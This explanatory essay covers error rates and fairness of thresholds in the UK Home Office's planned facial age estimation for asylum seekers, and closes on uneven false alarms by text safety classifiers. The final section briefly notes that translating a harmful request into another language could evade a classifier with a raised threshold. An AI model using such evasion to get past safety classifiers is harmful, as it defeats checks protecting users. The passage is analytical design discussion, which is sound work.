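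Another method is to compare two detectors that work differently, much as ecologists compare two samples to estimate an animal population. Suppose one detector finds 95 harmful messages, another finds 60, and 57 are on both lists. The first detector found 95% of the second one's messages. If their errors are independent, it also found about 95% of all harmful messages, so the total is about 95 × 60 / 57, or 100. But if both detectors tend to miss the same well-disguised messages, the real total is higher.

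Random checks would be much easier in age assessment, because mistakes there are far more common. The Home Office could pick 200 of the 1,885 people at random and offer each a fuller assessment, whether or not they had asked for one. If assessors found that 30% of the 200 were children, they would probably find between 24% and 36% if they assessed all 1,885. Campaigners estimate that each assessment costs £20,000, so 200 would cost about £4 million. Randomly reassessing people whom officials have accepted as children would be harder to justify, because many real children would have to go through another stressful assessment just to measure the error rate.

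Volunteers with proven birth dates can serve as planted test cases for measuring error rates. Mostad and Tamsen wanted the Swedish agency to give volunteers the same scans as asylum seekers, with the same readers. The volunteers might have had easier childhoods, which could have affected how their bones developed, so their error rate might not match that of asylum seekers. But about 250 boys aged 17 would be enough to measure an error rate of 20% to within 5 percentage points, a small number compared with the 9,280 males the agency tested in 2017 alone.

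## Whether one threshold is fair to every group

A department can keep its average error rate below 1% and still treat 5% of the children from one country as adults if it makes very few mistakes with everyone else. The UK government already has evidence that the kind of software it plans to use at the border performs very differently across groups.

### The plan for facial age estimation

Facial age estimation software analyses a photograph of a face using patterns it learned from many faces of known age. Its estimate, such as 19, is the score, and the challenge age is the threshold.

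The government announced in July 2025 that it would pursue this software, and it has dropped its plans for X-rays and scans. The Home Office is testing the software throughout 2026 and intends to use it at the border from 2027, though Jones (2026), a Home Office minister, told Parliament that the launch depends on further validation. Officers would consult the software only when they doubt someone's claimed age, and would still make the initial age decision. According to Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments*, the German company Cognitec is supplying the software under a three-year contract worth £322,000.

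The government has given two reasons for the plan, and they support different challenge ages. The Home Office's guide emphasises protecting children, which would justify a high challenge age. Alex Norris, the border security minister, wants adults who pose as children "identified, detained and removed without delay", which would require a lower one. The Home Office had not announced a challenge age when WIRED's *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks* appeared in June 2026.

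### What the tests found

In April 2025, civil servants reported on tests of seven algorithms using 2.5 million images. The Home Office refused to release the report, but Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit group of investigative journalists, obtained a leaked copy. The report deals mainly with the best of the seven algorithms, which on average estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18 and was less accurate for females. Its average error for males from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups. For sub-Saharan African girls under 18, the average error was 4.6 years.

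The Independent's *Home Office knew AI age checks for migrant children were flawed* (2026) reports that for someone aged 17 and a half, one estimate in 20 fell outside the range from 14 to 22.5. If the estimates follow a bell curve centred on the middle of that range, about 18.3, the algorithm would put about 55% of people that age over 18.

The software would probably perform worse in use than it did in this test, because most of the test images came from applications for visas and residence permits. Only about 500 people in the test had photographs from their first encounter with officials, which is when officers would use the software. Those photographs were "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people. The civil servants also thought the stress of the journey made some people look older, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of the poor photographs.

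Lighthouse Reports then analysed public test results for Cognitec's software from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) tested the software on several sets of photographs, including some that officers had taken with webcams at the US border. With a challenge age of 18, the software classified as adults more than two-thirds of the 16-year-olds in the border photographs and more than a third of those in better photographs from US immigration offices.

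The average error is a poor guide to this problem. For people aged 18 to 24, an earlier version of Cognitec's software had an average error of 2.5 years on the office photographs and 3.1 on the border ones, a difference of only 0.6 years. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* that an average doesn't show how many estimates are far too high, and those are the errors that lead to children being classified as adults.

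Region of birth made a large difference too. Cognitec's software classified more than half of 16-year-old West Africans as adults, but fewer than a quarter of Eastern Europeans of the same age. The difference between the sexes was less consistent, since boys fared worse in the border photographs and girls in the office ones.

People from sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 36% of the age assessments that officials raised in 2025, and Europeans for less than 2%. The software therefore seems to work worst for the largest group of people it would assess. But NIST's West African group doesn't include Sudanese or Eritreans, the two nationalities who now cross the Channel most often. NIST counts Sudan as East African and doesn't include Eritrea in any of its regions.

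### What the government and the supplier say

The Home Office replied that the software is an "assistive tool" that doesn't overrule human judgement, and that officers who are unsure will always treat a person as a child. It has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review the tests and trials independently. It also said that the leaked report's conclusions don't relate to its purchase of software from any supplier. Cognitec's software was among the seven products tested, but nobody outside the department knows whether it performed best.

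Cognitec said it couldn't discuss the Home Office project. It argued that every algorithm NIST tests performs differently for different groups, often because of image quality, and that the differences in its own software are small compared with those in software of similar accuracy. Some evidence supports this. Cognitec (2025) reports that an earlier version had the best average ranking across both sexes and all six regions in NIST's tests. *Biometric Update's NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the differences between groups are shrinking in the newest algorithms.

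However, even the fairest product available can be too inaccurate for this use. The promise about uncertain cases is also weaker than it sounds, because an estimate of 23 may make an officer feel certain that a 16-year-old is an adult. Officers may defer to the number, as reviewers may defer to a classifier's score.

### A higher challenge age and a wider gap

One remedy is a challenge age above 18. POST notes that services that must keep out under-18s commonly use 25. Asylum seekers without documents, however, usually lack the other proof of age that those services' customers can show. The leaked report warns that a challenge age of 25 would lead officials to treat a "large" number of adults as children.

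Lighthouse Reports found that when the challenge age rises from 18 to 24, the software classifies fewer 16-year-olds from every region as adults, but the relative difference between groups grows. A West African 16-year-old is more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to be classified as an adult at a challenge age of 18, and more than ten times as likely at 24.

To see how both can be true, suppose the age estimates for each group follow a bell curve. The estimates for West African 16-year-olds average 18.5 years, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and those for Eastern European 16-year-olds average 16.5, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

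| Challenge age | West African 16-year-olds classified as adults | Eastern European 16-year-olds classified as adults | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 56.6% | 27.4% | 2 | 29 |
| 20 | 30.9% | 8.1% | 4 | 23 |
| 22 | 12.2% | 1.4% | 9 | 11 |
| 24 | 3.3% | 0.13% | 25 | 3 |

A challenge age of 24 is three standard deviations above the Eastern European average, where hardly any estimates remain, but less than two above the West African average. A bell curve falls off faster further from the average, so as the challenge age rises, the Eastern European errors disappear much sooner than the West African ones. The exact ratio depends on the shape of the curves, but similar patterns are common when one group's scores are higher or more spread out than another's.

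The gap is a better guide to harm than the ratio, though critics of the higher challenge age can cite the ratio and its defenders can cite the gap. In this example, raising the challenge age cuts a West African boy's risk from 57% to 3%, and a lower ratio wouldn't help him if his own risk went back up. A department that promised to keep the ratio near 2 could do so by setting the challenge age at 18, which would be worse for children in both groups.

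The ratio still matters because nearly all the children the software continues to misclassify would come from one group. It can also show that the software is less suitable for that group, even when errors are rare.

### The same threshold for everyone

The simplest rule gives everyone the same challenge age. Two people with an estimate of 23 then get the same result, and officers don't have to ask where either person comes from. Many people think this is what equal treatment means.

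But an estimate of 23 isn't the same evidence for both groups. On the invented curves, about 7% of West African 16-year-olds would get an estimate that high, compared with about 0.5% of Eastern European 16-year-olds. Officials who treat the two estimates alike ignore what they know about the software.

English law recognises both concerns. Under the Equality Act 2010, a public body generally can't justify treating someone worse because of their race, which includes nationality and ethnic origin, although the act lets ministers authorise some such differences in immigration decisions. A uniform rule that puts one racial group at a particular disadvantage can also be unlawful, but the public body can defend it by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A uniform challenge age is therefore easier to defend than separate ones, though the Home Office would still have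 to justify its effects.

Public bodies also have a duty to look for such effects. In the *Bridges* case in 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force hadn't done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The Home Office has tested for bias and found it, so a court would be more likely to ask what it did with the results. Foxglove's *Email Shabana Mahmood*, a campaign page from October 2026, says the home secretary is refusing to publish the plan's impact assessments.

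Individual legal challenges are a poor way to correct a difference between groups. Jha notes that in *BF (Eritrea)* the Supreme Court expected people to deal with mistakes by challenging particular decisions. A West African boy who wins his case gets his recorded age corrected, but the judge may never see how often the software fails for others like him. Jha adds that calling the software "assistive" exempts it from most of the rules for high-risk AI.

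### A different threshold for each group

Officials could instead set a higher challenge age for groups whose ages the software tends to overestimate. Doctors already do something similar in medical age assessment, using separate reference figures for males and females because girls' bones mature earlier. Few people think it would be fairer to use the boys' figures for girls. The Swedish agency also changed its knee rule only for females.

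Separate thresholds for people from different regions are harder to defend. An undocumented person's nationality may be as uncertain as their age, and adults would have a reason to claim a nationality with a higher challenge age. The regional groups are also crude. NIST's East African region includes both Somalia and Tanzania, and somebody would have to decide which region to use for an Eritrean, or for a boy whose parents come from two regions.

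Setting separate thresholds for each group also raises a moral objection. An Eastern European boy of 17 with an estimated age of 23 might go to adult accommodation, while a West African with the same estimate went to a children's home, because of statistics about other people. Supporters can reply that a single threshold also relies on statistics about other people, since the software learned from their faces, and that it applies one group's pattern to everybody.

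Subtracting two years from every West African estimate has the same effect as raising the challenge age for West Africans by two years. In hiring, the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids both adjusting test scores by race or sex and using different cut-off scores. That law doesn't apply to British asylum decisions, but it shows that a correction can be politically unacceptable even when it makes the scores more accurate.

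### Which errors should be equal?

Another approach is to choose thresholds that give each group the same error rate. There are two error rates, though, and making one equal can leave the other unequal.

Suppose the software overestimates the ages of 22-year-olds by as much as those of 16-year-olds, with the same standard deviations as before. Its estimates for 22-year-olds then average 24.5 for West Africans and 22.5 for Eastern Europeans. The table compares three rules.

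| Challenge age | West African 16-year-olds treated as adults | Eastern European 16-year-olds treated as adults | West African 22-year-olds treated as children | Eastern European 22-year-olds treated as children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 for everyone | 3.3% | 0.13% | 43% | 73% |
| 25.5 for West Africans, 22.3 for Eastern Europeans | 1% | 1% | 63% | 47% |
| 25.5 for everyone | 1% | 0.02% | 63% | 88% |

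The second rule gives the children in both groups the same risk, but officials treat more West African adults as children. This happens because the software distinguishes 16-year-olds from 22-year-olds less clearly for West Africans, which changing the thresholds can't fix. To make both error rates the same across the two groups, officials would have to improve the software for West Africans or deliberately make it worse for Eastern Europeans.

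Even equal error rates wouldn't make a result equally reliable for both groups. Suppose that for each of two nationalities, officials wrongly treat 10% of children as adults and correctly identify 80% of adults. If half of the claimants from the first country are adults, about 11% of the people officials treat as adults will be children. If only a fifth of the claimants from the second country are adults, about 33% will be. An adult result would then be three times as likely to be wrong for the second group.

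Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this conflict arises with any imperfect test when two groups have different base rates. The test can't have equal rates of both errors across the groups and also give equally reliable results for each, so someone has to choose which kind of equality matters most.

In age assessment, the second view gives a reason to choose. If treating a child as an adult is the graver error, the risk of it should be below the same cap for children in every group. A single threshold can achieve this. In the table, a challenge age of 25.5 for everyone protects West African children as well as separate thresholds do, but officials then treat 88% of Eastern European 22-year-olds as children instead of 47%. Very few claimants are European, but many more adults would be treated as children if the software also works well for Afghans and Iranians, who were the largest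 groups crossing the Channel in 2024.

So it would be reasonable to set a single challenge age based on the group with the highest risk. But the foster carer described earlier would object, because the rule protects children from one kind of error by putting many more adults in children's homes.

### When officials should not use it at all

A strict challenge age may leave so few adults to identify that the software isn't worth using. Human Rights Watch's *UK* (2026) argues that the technology has no place in deciding whether a young person gets protection, and reports that the organisation and 62 other groups asked the Home Office to halt the plan. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the government's age estimation committee before the Home Office disbanded it in July 2025, called the software "hideously inaccurate". Another former member, Denise Syndercombe-Court, doesn't object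 to the software in principle but says she hasn't seen evidence that it is fair and proportionate.

The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium takes a middle position. According to EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*, it would accept the software only as advice, and only if the software is independently validated first and the young person gets the benefit of the doubt. These conditions are more demanding than the government's promise that a human will decide, because bad advice can lead a human to the wrong decision.

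Officers already make many mistakes without the software, which is the best argument against abandoning it. They may misjudge African children more often than European ones, but nobody seems to have published officers' error rates by the children's region of origin. A fair test would compare officers working alone with officers who see the software's estimate, using people of known age from each main group. If the software made decisions worse for any group, the Home Office shouldn't use it for that group.

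The Home Office could also let the software's estimate count only in the young person's favour. If an officer thought someone was an adult but the estimate was below the challenge age, the officer would have to treat him as a child. A high estimate would change nothing. With a challenge age of 24, the invented software would correct the decision for about 97% of the West African 16-year-olds whom officers had misjudged, and for almost all of the Eastern Europeans. These figures assume that officers and software make independent mistakes. They would probably be lower in practice, because an exhausted face could lead both to overestimate age.

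Before launching the software, the department could set a maximum error rate for every large group and publish each group's results. It would need first-encounter photographs of far more people than the 500 or so in the 2025 tests. If those tests included 100 African children and the software misclassified three, the true error rate for African children could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. New tests should also include 17-year-olds, since Lighthouse Reports' comparison covers only 16-year-olds, who are probably easier to classify correctly.

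### Languages, dialects and topics

Text safety classifiers also make more mistakes for some people than for others. The clearest recent evidence is that error rates vary by topic. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged advanced chemistry questions far more often than easier ones, and the reasoning classifier that Chegini and colleagues tested in 2026 made similar errors on safe text about dangerous subjects. A single threshold therefore burdens a chemist much more than someone who asks for recipes.

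SEA-SafeguardBench, the 2025 test of safety classifiers in Southeast Asian languages, found that they performed worse on those languages than on English. Depending on the classifier, this can lead to more refusals of harmless requests, more harmful answers, or both.

The best-known evidence on dialects is a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, which found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. One cause was the training labels. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. A company can't correct this kind of error with separate thresholds if it measures fairness with the same biased labels, because flagging a harmless tweet that the labellers called offensive will count as correct.

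AI companies usually don't know a user's ethnicity, but they can easily identify the language and often the topic. They could set a separate threshold for each language or topic without classifying anyone by race. But people can switch languages far more easily than a claimant can change his face. If a company raised its threshold for Thai to reduce false alarms, someone with a harmful request could translate it into Thai to avoid being flagged.

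Companies should also check for differences between groups at every threshold they use, because the effect that Lighthouse Reports found with challenge ages can happen with any score. Suppose harmless messages in one dialect tend to score slightly higher than those in another. At the threshold for refusals, speakers of the first dialect might get twice as many false alarms as speakers of the second. At the much higher threshold for bans, there would be fewer false alarms, but speakers of the first dialect might get ten times as many as speakers of the second. A company that tested only its refusals would miss this larger difference, which would affect people who could lose their accounts.
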